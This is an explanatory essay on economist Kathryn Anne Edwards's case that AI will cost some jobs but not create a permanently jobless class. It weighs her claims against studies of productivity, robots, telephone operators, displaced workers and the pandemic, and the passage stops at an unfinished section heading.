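# Kathryn Anne Edwards on what past automation implies for AI and jobs

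## Who is Kathryn Anne Edwards, and what does she say past automation shows?

Kathryn Anne Edwards is an American labor economist. In 2026 she argued, from the history of workplace technology, that artificial intelligence (AI) will put some people out of work but will not create a permanently unemployed class, and that the harm depends mostly on public policy. She studied unemployment long before she wrote about AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank where she worked before graduate school, lists her early reports, including one on the class of 2011 entering a bad labor market without a safety net. She then earned a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a dissertation on unemployment insurance. According to the show notes of her podcast, Optimist Economy, her professional summary of that system is "it sucks". After her doctorate, according to CDE's *Alumni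 Profile*, from the university's Center for Demography and Ecology, she was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, and a professor at its graduate school. She now works as an independent consultant, writes a column for Bloomberg Opinion and hosts the podcast with the editor Robin Rauzi.

Edwards has made her case about AI in columns and conversations, not in a research paper. It starts with a spring 2026 podcast episode on occupations that technology has eliminated. Three linked Bloomberg columns followed in May. In the first, she proposed a new unemployment insurance system, and in the second, a separate program for people who search for a long time and find nothing. The third, *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, was about the poor quality of the remaining jobs. She explained her reasoning at more length in two interviews. She spoke with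 the technology journalist Casey Newton in early June for Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, and with the podcast Pitchfork Economics in mid-2026.

Her view has shifted a little over time. In April 2025 she and Rauzi discussed a newspaper report that computer-programming jobs were vanishing, and the show notes collected in My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes du podcast Optimist Economy* describe her reaction as "ho-hum". In the notes for a July episode, the answer to whether AI explained new graduates' trouble finding work was a flat no. By June 2026 she was telling Newton that AI might explain some of the trouble for some graduates, and that she believed AI was already causing both job loss and job growth. Her proposed remedy hardly changed. In September 2025, months before she tied the proposal to AI, she was already calling for the country to scrap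 unemployment insurance and start again. In mid-2026 she and Rauzi took listeners' questions in *Optimist Q&A* about robots taking all the jobs and about what happens if the AI bubble bursts.

### The terms she relies on

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose ten people in an office write 100 reports a week, and with new software the same ten people write 200 in the same hours. Productivity has doubled. Labor demand is how many workers, and of what kind, employers want to hire at a given wage, and the doubling does not settle it. If customers still want 100 reports, the office needs five people. If reports have become so much cheaper that customers want 300, it needs fifteen. (With hours per person fixed, the number of workers is just total output divided by output per worker, so everything turns on which of the two grows faster.)

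Automation can change what kind of workers employers need, as well as how many. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, noted that electrification and computerization often favored better-educated workers. He also stressed that wages depend not only on demand but also on the supply of skills, unions and minimum wages.

Displacement means losing a job because the work is no longer needed, not because of anything the worker did. A machine can take over a task without displacing the worker, because a job is a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, for example, searches documents but also keeps clients informed. If software does the searching, the job disappears only if the employer decides that the remaining work isn't worth a salary or gives it to someone else. James Manyika of Google, an earlier guest in the Platformer series, made the related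 point that a task is much easier to automate than a job.

AI exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Most researchers have had experts or a model judge this from the tasks listed in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. A newer approach uses records of how people use AI. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, took their scores from records of what people do with Anthropic's model Claude, and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored 0.5 or more. Neither kind of score predicts job loss, because a highly exposed worker may simply get faster and keep the job. Exposure tends to be higher among better-paid Americans, though Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, added that this depends on how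 they use AI. Edwards assumes a similar pattern when she writes that AI is poised to destroy good jobs, meaning well-paid ones with benefits.

### The argument in six steps

Edwards makes her argument in pieces, and the pieces fit together as a chain of six claims.

Edwards says new technology first affects the economy by letting workers produce more, which changes whom firms want to employ. She told Pitchfork Economics that once employees can do more than before, their employer will want a different staff. The total number of workers could rise or fall.

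Second, the change is slow. In the same interview, she said that almost a century of American productivity figures shows no jumps that anyone could identify as the arrival of computers, the internet or Microsoft Office. Her explanation is that developing a technology, adopting it and changing labor demand happen at different speeds, though people tend to treat them as one process. Engineers can develop a technology quickly, but workplaces take much longer to adopt it because workers and employers have to get comfortable with it. Labor demand does not change at the same pace as adoption either. So, on her account, a model that improves every few months does not mean that employment will change every few months.

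Edwards's third claim is that nobody can count the jobs lost and gained with any confidence, either during the change or long afterwards. She told Newton that someone will have a figure for what computers did to total employment, but that the figure would fill one paragraph and the caveats ten pages. A company that blames AI for a layoff may have over-hired in the pandemic or be worried about the economy, and may not know which reason mattered most.

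Fourth, most people who lose their jobs find others, and a minority do not. Edwards wrote in her second column that half of unemployed workers find a position within three months, and she expects most people who lose jobs to AI to fare similarly. She also thinks AI will displace too few workers for the worst scenario. The estimates she has seen range from 5 to 15 million lost jobs, or roughly 3 to 9 percent of the country's workforce of about 170 million. But she acknowledges that some people search as hard as they can and get nothing until they change either the job they are looking for or their résumé. She told Newton that their share has grown in the past and could grow again.

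Edwards also argues that the damage from job loss depends on the safety net and the quality of the other jobs available, and her politics rests on this claim. Her main evidence for the safety net is the pandemic, when the economy shed 22.5 million jobs in about five weeks and, with heavy government support, the labor market recovered within three years. Job quality matters because an office worker with health insurance and paid leave who can find only low-wage shift work is still much worse off, even without being unemployed. She told Pitchfork Economics that this gap is part of what people fear about AI, since they could take another job but the jobs at the bottom are terrible. The podcast had already made the same argument in its April 2025 show notes, which attributed the pain of technological transitions to "gutted worker protections."

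Her sixth claim is that government should act now. She thinks knowing that layoffs are coming is enough reason to act, and that waiting for a better estimate is a way of not helping. She asked Newton, would you act differently if it were 7 million people instead of 7.5 million?

What she wants in place is fairly specific. Her first column set out three tiers of unemployment benefit:

- for the first six to eight weeks, a generous payment to anyone who says they are unemployed, including people who quit or were fired;
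- after that, up to about six months of smaller payments, with meetings with an employment counselor;
- from six months on, a long-term program that combines cash with training or education.

In the second column, Edwards proposed that the long-term program include help moving to a place with more jobs, seed money for a small business, training tied to what local employers need, and possibly public employment. She expected health insurance to be the biggest obstacle, since so many Americans get theirs through an employer, and proposed enrolling people in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits. In the third column, she also called for better labor standards for jobs at the bottom of the labor market, and rejected a universal basic income as a substitute for any of these measures.

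The sixth step does not rely heavily on history. In the columns, Edwards took AI job loss as a given and allowed that it could be "subtle" or "catastrophic". Someone who thinks she is wrong about how slowly technology spreads could therefore still accept her case for a new unemployment system, and might want it sooner. However, her denial that AI will produce a permanently jobless class does depend on her reading of the past.

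### The shoe factory

Newton pressed her on this point in June, asking whether she doubted AI executives' claim that the models will get good enough for firms to hire far fewer people. She did not doubt it, and said that a company will be able to run with two workers where it had ten, or 20 where it had 200, and "that will happen, absolutely."

She then asked him to think of people making shoes in 1905, 2005 and 2105. The factory had many workers in 1905 and will have few in 2105. Edwards therefore concedes that technology can permanently remove most of the workers from an industry. She concedes the same about occupations. The show notes for the spring podcast episode list switchboard operators, typists and secretaries among the occupations that technology slowly eliminated, and add that the United States did little for the people who lost out.

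Edwards rejects the further inference that because a factory needs few people, tens of millions across the country will never work again. She attributes the phrase "idle class" for such people to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other AI executives. The inference leaves out what happens outside the factory. If a firm that would have employed 200 people employs 20, Edwards said, the other 180 look for work elsewhere, and the vast majority find it. Whether they do depends on whether people across the economy are still buying things, and we can infer little about that from the firm's own need for labor. On this view, a slump in technology jobs would resemble earlier slumps in single industries, from which the economy recovered.

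Edwards called the idea of an idle class "borderline absurd", but said in the same answer that she could see how it might happen, though it would be unlike anything that has happened before and a lot would have to go wrong. She thinks it is unlikely rather than impossible, and the history of shoemaking supports her only so far as AI, like a machine that stitched soles, cannot also do the work that displaced workers move on to. People who expect mass permanent unemployment think that AI could eventually do that work too.

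Edwards partly answers this. Someone who worked in AI told her that the technology differs from earlier ones because it replaces human intelligence, which she took to imply that factory workers had not been using any. She calls much of the talk about AI and jobs classist, and asks why 5 million threatened jobs should count as a crisis when the 7.5 million people already unemployed do not. She has a point about whose job loss gets attention, but it doesn't settle whether AI will also be able to do the displaced office worker's next job.

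### Between the forecasts

The loudest predictions of mass job loss have come from people who build AI. The writer Cal Newport recounted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested more than once that AI tools will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. Newport also observed that some of these executives had begun to moderate their predictions, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson noticed the same change in Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Edwards said in June that the talk of a permanent idle class all came, in her assessment, from AI founders. But some economists take the possibility seriously. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Anton Korinek discussed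 what changes if labor stops being the main bottleneck in production, which would remove the mechanism that has always put displaced people back to work.

Others see little job loss so far or expect little to come. The economist Jed Kolko, in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), discussed why AI has shown up in stock prices and investment but so far hardly in labor markets. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Newton that AI gives engineers more to do. Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming tool Claude Code, expects software engineering as we know it to end, but he also expects a new "builder" profession to create more jobs than the change destroys.

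On total employment, Edwards is much closer to this second group. She disagrees with them about the implications, because she thinks even an ordinary amount of job loss does serious harm in a country with a weak safety net. The think tank Equitable Growth took a similar position in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, arguing that the pace and size of AI job loss are uncertain but that this is no excuse for delay.

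Newton asked Edwards whether she thought that AI is a normal technology and that this time is not different. "Of course it's different," she said, adding that every technology is. She would accept that AI was a real exception once it had a tangible effect on the economy.

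## Can anyone count the jobs that a technology destroys or creates?

If AI has a tangible effect on the economy, it should appear in labor productivity, or output per hour. Edwards says the American figures show no jump from computers, the internet or office software. On Pitchfork Economics she added that none of these technologies had a "rapture event", in which everyone suddenly became ten times as productive or employers laid people off en masse. She is right that productivity didn't jump, but its rate of growth did change, and many economists attribute that to computers.

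### What computers did to productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output per hour for American businesses outside farming. Average growth comes out roughly as follows:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.5% |

Output per hour climbs fairly smoothly on a chart, with no single year standing out, but the change in slope matters a lot. Nine years of growth at 3 percent a year raise output per hour by about 30 percent, compared with 14 percent at the earlier pace. By 2004, an hour of work therefore produced roughly a seventh more than it would have if growth had stayed at that earlier pace.

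Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth in the second half of the 1990s. The case that technology drove productivity growth is weaker for the years after 2000, when firms cut their technology spending but productivity kept growing quickly. Productivity growth then slowed as smartphones and cloud computing were spreading.

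When Edwards discussed this with Platformer, Newton brought up Solow's paradox, the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 and offices were filling up with machines, yet productivity was growing at about half its postwar rate. This was partly because computers were still a small share of firms' equipment, and partly because firms had to reorganize around them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that while a firm retrains its staff and redesigns its procedures, the statistics count those hours as work but don't count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

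Edwards answered Newton by joking that AI is like teenage sex, in that everyone talks about it and no one is doing it, but the paradox mostly supports her. The speed-up came about fourteen years after the IBM PC, the sort of delay between invention and adoption that she describes. Telephone switching took longer. In the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, Webb, an economist, noted that inventors had automated the operator's job by 1892, but the number of human operators peaked only in 1920, when AT&T was the largest employer in the country. MIT's *2020 Final Report* (2020), by a task force of faculty and students, described delays in robots and self-driving cars too, with companies pushing back their deadlines as promises turned into pilot trials.

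So I would keep her explanation and drop the suggestion that computers left no trace. But we couldn't use even a clear trace in productivity to count jobs. American productivity grew fast both in the years before 2000, when employers hired so many people that unemployment fell to 4 percent, and just after the 2001 recession, when they kept cutting jobs until 2003.

### Studies that do attribute job losses

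Edwards also told Newton that it is very hard, even after the fact, to show that a technology caused a change in jobs, rather than something else happening at the same time. She names no study of robots or computerization in her columns and interviews on AI, but she says economists try to identify a technology's effect by looking for occupations or industries that depart from the overall trend or from their own past.

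*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is the best-known attempt for robots. They divided the United States into 722 local labor markets, areas within which people commute, and compared how they changed between 1990 and 2007. They calculated how many robots each industry had added per 1,000 workers, then used the share of each area's workers already in each industry to estimate the area's exposure to robots. If a fifth of an area's workers made cars, carmakers added ten robots per 1,000 workers, and no other local industry added any, the area's exposure would be two robots per 1,000 workers.

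American firms might have bought robots because of something that was also reducing employment, such as a local wage dispute. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from adoption in the same industries in Europe, which local conditions in Ohio are unlikely to have influenced. They also allowed for Chinese imports, offshoring and investment in computers, and checked that the most exposed areas had not already been doing worse before 1990.

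Their headline result is that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the employment rate, the share of the population in work, by about 0.2 percentage points, and wages by about 0.4 percent. Take a town with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of whom have jobs:

- One more robot per 1,000 workers means 60 new robots.
- A fall of 0.2 points in the employment rate means 200 fewer people in work, or a little over three per robot.
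- Someone on $50,000 a year earns about $200 less.

This example is simplified, because the 0.2 points is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the whole country, which allows for the benefits that other areas get from cheaper goods. The raw gap between a more exposed town and a less exposed one is nearly twice as large, about 0.39 points, or 390 jobs in this example.

American industry added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national loss comes to roughly 400,000 jobs, or about 0.3 percent of employment. The Economic Policy Institute, replying to the 2017 version of the paper, objected that the media were eager to believe in a robot apocalypse on very little evidence. I think that complaint is fair. A loss of this size is serious for particular towns, but it can't explain much of what has gone wrong for American workers.

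Computers seem to have affected employment differently from robots. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), compared American areas by how much of their work was routine and therefore easy to computerize. In areas with more routine work, the mix of occupations shifted but total employment did not fall. It did fall in areas facing competition from Chinese imports. Robots don't always reduce total employment, though. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that each robot there eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs offset the loss. Manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones.

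It is hard to attribute job changes to a technology, but economists have done it for one technology over one period. They measured something narrower than what people usually ask for.

### Why the local results do not add up to a national count

Comparing places shows only the difference between them. Suppose robots directly eliminate 300 jobs in town A but also make goods cheaper, so shoppers everywhere have more to spend, and their spending creates 100 jobs in every town, including A. Town A then has 200 fewer jobs, and town B, which has no robots, has 100 more. An economist comparing the two towns finds a gap of 300 jobs and correctly attributes it to robots.

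But we can't tell from the gap between A and B whether the country gained or lost jobs. If the country consists of A and B, it has lost 100 jobs. If it consists of A and four towns like B, it has gained 200. The measured gap is 300 in both cases, because the comparison cancels out anything that happens to all the towns equally.

Part of Edwards's claim holds, because getting from the gap to a total requires a model of how spending and trade spread the gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo used such a model to get from a gap of 0.39 points to a total of 0.2, so their total depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data. The World Economic Forum's *This is why the US isn't ready for automation* (2017) reports that Restrepo conceded that his research covers mostly the "debit column" and that the benefits of robots are even harder to measure.

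The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that is generally favorable to new technology, has made a national tally, going through American occupations back to 1850. Its report *False Alarmism* (2017) concluded that in no decade had technology directly created more jobs than it eliminated. It argues that total employment grew anyway because higher productivity raised wages and lowered prices, and people spent the difference on everything from groceries to doctors. I find this explanation plausible, but the count has the problem Edwards describes, since someone has to decide which losses technology caused, and most of the gains are in jobs like nursing that nobody would trace back to a machine.

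Longer histories have the same limit. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) matched the text of patents going back to 1850 with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, then compared the results with census employment. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, manual tasks accounted for 88 percent of patents in 1850 and about 60 percent in 2010, while the share for cognitive tasks rose from roughly 8 to 36 percent.

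The method measures separately how much of an occupation's work new technology can do and whether that work is concentrated in a few tasks. A single exposure score combines the two. When technology can do nearly everything a junior worker does, as it may in a call center, employment in the occupation falls. A professor who hands copy-editing to a chatbot has more time for research and teaching, which reduces the effect on employment. Firms that become more productive also hire more people of all kinds. Over the twentieth century, technology on net shifted demand toward occupations whose workers were better educated, better paid and more often women. Liu and colleagues then modeled AI's effects and projected a shift in the opposite direction.

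These findings are all relative. In the podcast *What jobs will be most affected by AI?* (Eberly, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), Dimitris Papanikolaou stressed that there was "very little we can say about the overall level" of employment. He also warned that the study follows jobs, not the people who held them.

David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers avoided the attribution problem by asking only how fast the mix of jobs was changing. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), they added up the changes in each occupation's share of employment. If secretaries go from 5 percent of all jobs to 3 percent and programmers from 1 percent to 3, that makes four points of change. By this measure, the job mix changed more slowly in 1990–2017, the era of the office computer and the internet, than in any other period since 1880. Change seems to have sped up since. Retail sales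 employment, for example, fell by a quarter in a decade, and they went little further than calling online shopping the likely reason. The study is useful evidence for Edwards's view that technology works slowly, although its measure doesn't show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell.

### AI and young workers

Economists trying to identify AI's effects have to do all this while the change is still under way. Newton cited Bureau of Labor Statistics data to Edwards showing that employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 0.2 percent while employment elsewhere had risen by 0.8 percent. She called it "illustrative, but not definitive." Companies in those fields often depend on investors' money, so worries about interest rates could also slow their hiring.

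She reads the weak market for young workers the same way. She finds it plausible that a firm whose staff get more done with a chatbot will expand without hiring. But the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and she says the labor market peaked about three months later and has been weakening since. When many people apply for each job, employers ask for more, so beginners lose out even if nothing has been automated. After the 2008 financial crisis, she recalled, jobs with the same title suddenly required a master's degree or three years' experience. She concluded that a weak labor market "would explain almost everything going on with young people", with AI as at most a partial cause.

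Some of the timing supports Edwards. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses New York Fed figures to show that recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers as a whole, and that this advantage was already changing before the pandemic, years before ChatGPT was released.

The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. The study sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and followed employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. It found no economy-wide job loss. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

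The gap is among people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, that leaves 89 in the exposed occupations, 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young people comes from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them, much as in German manufacturing.

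Is this AI or interest rates? Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth with the least exposed:

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| How suited the occupation is to working from home | −15.2 points |
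| The share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference, which counts against the simplest version of Edwards's explanation. The test isn't decisive, because the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It also doesn't test her point about rising requirements, which could hurt beginners in office jobs generally.

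Education matters much more, since allowing for it halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave open two explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs. Or AI may be good at what people learn in college, in which case allowing for education also removes part of the effect of AI.

Another reason for caution is that exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom, although the gap is now about 17 points wider than in 2018–2019. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large national Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The strongest sign that AI is involved is that the declines are in occupations where people use it to automate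 work, not in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive, not causal.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens related young people's employment to conditions in their state, including the number of job openings and the demand for AI skills. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by 2.2 points and their unemployment rate rose by 3.5 points. The general decline in job openings explained the largest share of these changes. Growing demand for AI jobs accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in the employment rate, or one point, and about a third of the rise in unemployment.

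Those percentages are not shares of a total, because some factors offset others. Among recent graduates, falling job openings alone predicted a 2.2-point rise in unemployment and AI demand predicted a further 1.7 points, but the actual rise was only 2.0 points. An "AI job" here is a posting in which an employer asks for AI skills, which doesn't show that software replaced anyone. If employers now want beginners who already know machine learning, that is an example of the rising requirements Edwards describes.

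This evidence supports her view that AI is a partial cause, but "almost everything" goes too far. In the St. Louis Fed analysis, the business cycle plays the largest role but AI still plays a substantial one, and the gap in the payroll data kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

### Acting without the number

Edwards responds to all this by asking whether anyone would act differently if the number were 7 million jobs or 7.5 million. She told Newton she would doubt that anyone who would cared about helping the people affected. I think she is right when the decision is whether to fix unemployment insurance. Someone who has lost a job needs income whether the cause was a chatbot or higher interest rates, and it would be perverse to delay the payment until economists had agreed on which it was.

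But 7 and 7.5 million are conveniently close together, while the estimates she cites run from 5 to 15 million. If each person needed $20,000 of help, Congress would have to find $100 billion under the lowest estimate and $300 billion under the highest.

The speed of job losses matters at least as much as their total. If AI displaced ten million people over ten years and each needed help for six months, about 83,000 people would lose their jobs each month and around half a million would be receiving help at any one time. If the losses all came in one year, the number receiving help would be closer to five million. The pandemic showed how a sudden rush strains the offices that process unemployment claims. The National Employment Law Project's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) reports that new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Edwards wrote that the unemployment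 insurance system was so inadequate that Congress had to build a new program while propping up the old one.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* recommends preparing for a range of scenarios, which doesn't require an exact forecast and seems a better response to the uncertainty than treating the number of jobs as irrelevant. It also helps to know whether the losses come from layoffs or from reduced hiring, because American unemployment benefits depend on past earnings. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, many of the people it hurts will be graduates who have never had a job, and most of them would get nothing under the present rules.

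## Do workers displaced by technology find other work?

Edwards's case against an idle class, whose members would look for work without ever finding it, depends more on how long people stay out of work than on how many jobs AI eliminates. The number of unemployed people is roughly the number who start looking for work each month multiplied by how many months they search. If 2 million people start each month and each searches for three months, 6 million are unemployed at any one time. That number could reach 24 million if four times as many people started looking each month, or if each search took a year.

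Edwards expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, but she also expects that a minority won't, and that minority could grow. She told Platformer that the jobs exposed to AI employ too few people to put tens of millions out of work, because American workers "don't all work in AI and tech."

The claim about exposed jobs is the weakest part of Edwards's argument, because AI exposure extends well beyond tech. In October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), about 74 million Americans worked in management, professional and related occupations and another 30 million in sales and office jobs. Together they made up 63 percent of everyone employed. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* cites a Brookings finding that generative AI could reshape half the workload of nearly a third of the workforce,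 or more than 50 million people. Most of them may keep their jobs, but Edwards has to show either that employers will displace few exposed workers or that those they displace will find other work.

### How long unemployment lasts

Edwards told Newton that the average unemployment spell is less than three months long. Whether that is right depends on which average is used, the median or the mean. The median is the middle value. The mean is the total number of weeks divided by the number of people, so a few very long spells pull it up. If five people have been out of work for 2, 4, 8, 20 and 100 weeks, the median is 8 weeks and the mean is almost 27.

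In October 2026 the median duration of unemployment was 11.9 weeks, just under three months, and the mean was 27.1 weeks, more than six months. Edwards's statement fits the median but not the mean. The mean is higher because some people search for a very long time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), 1.26 million people, nearly a fifth of the unemployed, had been out of work for a year or more.

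Both averages describe unfinished spells, because the bureau asks people who are still unemployed how long they have been looking. Their full searches will be longer than they report. But a monthly survey is much more likely to catch someone in a long search than in a short one. Suppose that every month nine people begin a one-month search and one person begins a year-long search. At any time, nine people are in short searches and twelve are in long ones. More than half of the unemployed are then in year-long searches, although only one in ten searches lasts a year and the mean finished search is 2.1 months.

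Dividing the number of unemployed people by the number who became unemployed in the past month gives a rough estimate of how long spells of unemployment last, on average, by the time they end. For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* gives 7.3 million unemployed people, 2.4 million of whom had been looking for work for less than five weeks. The average is therefore about 3.1 months, and the October 2026 figures give 3.3. The method assumes that about the same number of people become unemployed each month, but it suggests that Edwards is about right for finished spells too.

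However, a spell of unemployment can end without a job. When long-term unemployment reached record levels after the 2007–2009 recession, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring how long people took either to find work or to give up, as its *Length of job search for the unemployed* (2012) explains. People who give up no longer count as unemployed. In November 2026, according to the bureau's monthly jobs report, 6.9 million people were unemployed and another 5.5 million wanted a job but weren't counted, mostly because they hadn't looked recently. Short spells alone therefore don't show that most people find work.

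The minority Edwards worries about has also grown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 21 percent of unemployed people in 2019 had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more. In November 2026 it was 28 percent, even though the unemployment rate was only 4 percent. The median length of an unfinished spell of unemployment rose from 8.9 weeks in 2023 to 9.9 in 2025 and 11.9 in October 2026. Edwards wrote in her first column that most spells last under ten weeks, which now looks slightly optimistic.

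These averages also cover everyone looking for work, including students seeking a first job, parents returning to work and people who have quit. Only about a quarter of the unemployed in October had permanently lost a job. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may find it much harder to get work than the average jobseeker, so evidence about displaced workers is a better test.

### Telephone operators

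In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's telephone network, which let callers dial for themselves. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the consequences in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

AT&T switched cities to dialing at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities that had switched with women in cities that still relied on operators. Many young women in this period stopped working when they married, and others lost their jobs in the Depression, but this happened in both groups of cities. Women usually changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow individual women from one census to the next.

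Ten years after the switch, the women who had been working as operators were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in lower-paying occupations or not working at all. But young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have jobs as young women in other cities, because secretarial work and lower-paid service jobs, such as those in restaurants, had grown enough to replace the switchboard jobs.

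So automation eliminated most of a large occupation without leaving a generation of women idle, as Edwards would expect. But total employment held up partly because younger women took different jobs, which didn't help a 35-year-old operator who never worked again. So far with AI, the pattern appears reversed, since the payroll records show beginners losing ground in exposed occupations while experienced workers hold on.

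### Factory workers

American manufacturing employment fell 41 percent, from a peak of 19.6 million in June 1979 to 11.5 million in December 2009. According to Quartz, it collapsed five times, each time tied to a recession, and never fully recovered from any of them. In October 2026 it was 12.7 million. Total payroll employment rose from about 90 million to 159 million between 1979 and 2026, so the rest of the economy added roughly 76 million jobs. Automation was one cause of the factory job losses and imports were another. Robots account for a small part of the losses.

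Those totals don't show what happened to the people who lost factory jobs. Every two years, the government asks a large sample of households whether anyone lost a job in the previous three years because an employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished the position. This is close to displacement as Edwards uses the idea, though the survey doesn't record whether technology was the reason. The latest results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), concentrate on the 3.3 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years. In January 2026 their situation was as follows:

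| Workers displaced in 2023–2025 | Employed | Looking for work | Not looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Aged 25–54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| Aged 55–64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| From manufacturing | 68.6% | 13.5% | 17.9% |
| From professional and technical services | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |

About two-thirds had found work, a clear majority but not the "vast majority" Edwards described to Newton. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey and would probably find work later. But the share was only moderately higher in the stronger labor market covered by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020). Age matters a great deal, and many who found work earned less than before.

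Former factory workers were slightly more likely to be working than displaced workers in general. People from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and software, were more than twice as likely as former factory workers to still be looking for work. This is the kind of white-collar work most exposed to AI, but it would be premature to blame AI, because the samples for single industries are small and the bureau found little difference in reemployment between broad occupational groups.

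Whether displaced workers find other work also depends on where they live. Quartz reports that the communities hit hardest by the decline of manufacturing never fully recovered. A national gain of 76 million jobs does little to help a laid-off machinist who can't sell his house and move to where the jobs are.

### The pandemic comparison

Edwards's favorite answer to predictions of mass job loss is the pandemic. She told Pitchfork Economics that its 22.5 million job losses exceeded any single estimate she had seen for AI. By her account, half of leisure and hospitality workers lost their jobs within three weeks. Congress responded with larger unemployment benefits, stimulus checks, pauses on loan payments and protection from eviction. People began spending again, employers rehired, and the labor market recovered within three years.

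The main objection is that most of these people still had a job to go back to. In April 2020, about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed were on temporary layoff, meaning they expected their employer to recall them. A restaurant that closed for the virus needed its cooks again when it reopened, but a firm that has automated its bookkeeping won't need its bookkeepers back when the economy improves.

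The people who lost jobs permanently in the pandemic are a better comparison, and their recovery was slower. Their number rose from 2 million in April 2020 to about 3.7 million that November, while the number on temporary layoff fell below 3 million. The median unfinished spell of unemployment grew from 9.1 weeks in 2019 to 16.5 weeks in 2021.

Edwards replies that the type of job didn't matter, because the problem was that people had no income. She told Newton that policy should respond to "the person, not the former employer." This is a good argument about benefits. A bookkeeper needs to pay the rent as much as a cook does, and if both can keep spending, they help keep other people in work. She also cites San Francisco Fed research showing that even an extra $600 a week did not discourage people from taking jobs. But replacing income doesn't create a vacancy that suits the bookkeeper, and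 the pandemic is poor evidence that 22 million people can change occupations in three years, since most of them didn't have to.

### How large are the forecasts?

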